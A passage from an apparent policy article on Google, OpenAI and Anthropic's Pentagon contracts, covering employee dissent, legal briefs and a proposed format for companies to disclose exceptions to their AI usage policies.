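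Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, thought that layoffs had left technology workers with less influence. She also said that Google had learned from Maven and closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which made it harder for staff to organise. The anonymous researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal because management had never clearly told them. By then, Google's competitors had accepted similar terms, and the government had just punished the one company that refused.

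OpenAI's employees may have had more success. The company's February deal led to dissent among staff, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The March additions on surveillance followed within days of the original agreement, but they did not change the terms on autonomous weapons. Employees probably deserve some of the credit for the additions, but their influence can't be separated from that of the customers and outside lawyers who were complaining at the same time.

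Legal experts who compared what was known of the two deals thought Google's was weaker. Charlie Bullock told Fortune that it lacked even the contractual guarantee on domestic surveillance that OpenAI seemed to have obtained. Public pressure may have made the difference, since OpenAI had faced far more of it. But the comparison is uncertain because most of both contracts is secret.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in the Washington case supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. In the California case, 38 people working in AI warned in a brief that the government's actions would discourage professionals from discussing the technology's risks openly. The court cited that brief when it found that the actions threatened to suppress debate.

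### Disclosing a conflict without revealing secrets

The DeepMind researcher hoped that staff could use their remaining influence to get more transparency from Google. A company can explain that a contract departs from its published commitments without releasing the contract. It should negotiate permission to do so before it signs, because the contract may forbid it to discuss the work. The notice needs four pieces of information:

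1. **The commitment.** Name the document, its version and the exact rule. State whether the contract removes the rule or only narrows it.
2. **The class of deployment exempted.** A broad description is enough, such as "models supplied to US defence agencies on classified networks". The Pentagon has already published the names of its suppliers for those networks, so this would not expose an operation.
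3. **Who approved the exception.** Give the person's position and the date. Approval by the chief executive means something different from approval by a sales manager.
4. **Who reviewed it.** State whether the reviewer worked for the company, had the clearance to read any classified annex, and saw the whole contract.

An invented example shows how little space this takes:

> Our March 1 usage policy's ban on tracking people without their consent does not apply to models we supply to US defence agencies on classified networks. Our chief executive approved this exception on May 4. An outside reviewer with a security clearance read the full contract, including its annex.

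A notice like this would have disclosed in January 2026 that Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, without revealing a target, a method or the name of a unit.

The company should publish its notices on fixed dates, such as the first day of each quarter, so that the timing does not reveal when it signed a new contract. It should publish a notice even when it has no exceptions to report, so that readers can tell if one is missing.

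If the agency does not let the company describe an exception, the company can ask to publish one sentence saying that its usage policy has exceptions it may not describe. It can also give the details to the Pentagon's inspector general or a congressional committee through a channel approved for classified material. If the agency will not allow even that sentence, the company still has to decide whether to sign. It should at least stop saying that the commitment applies to every customer.
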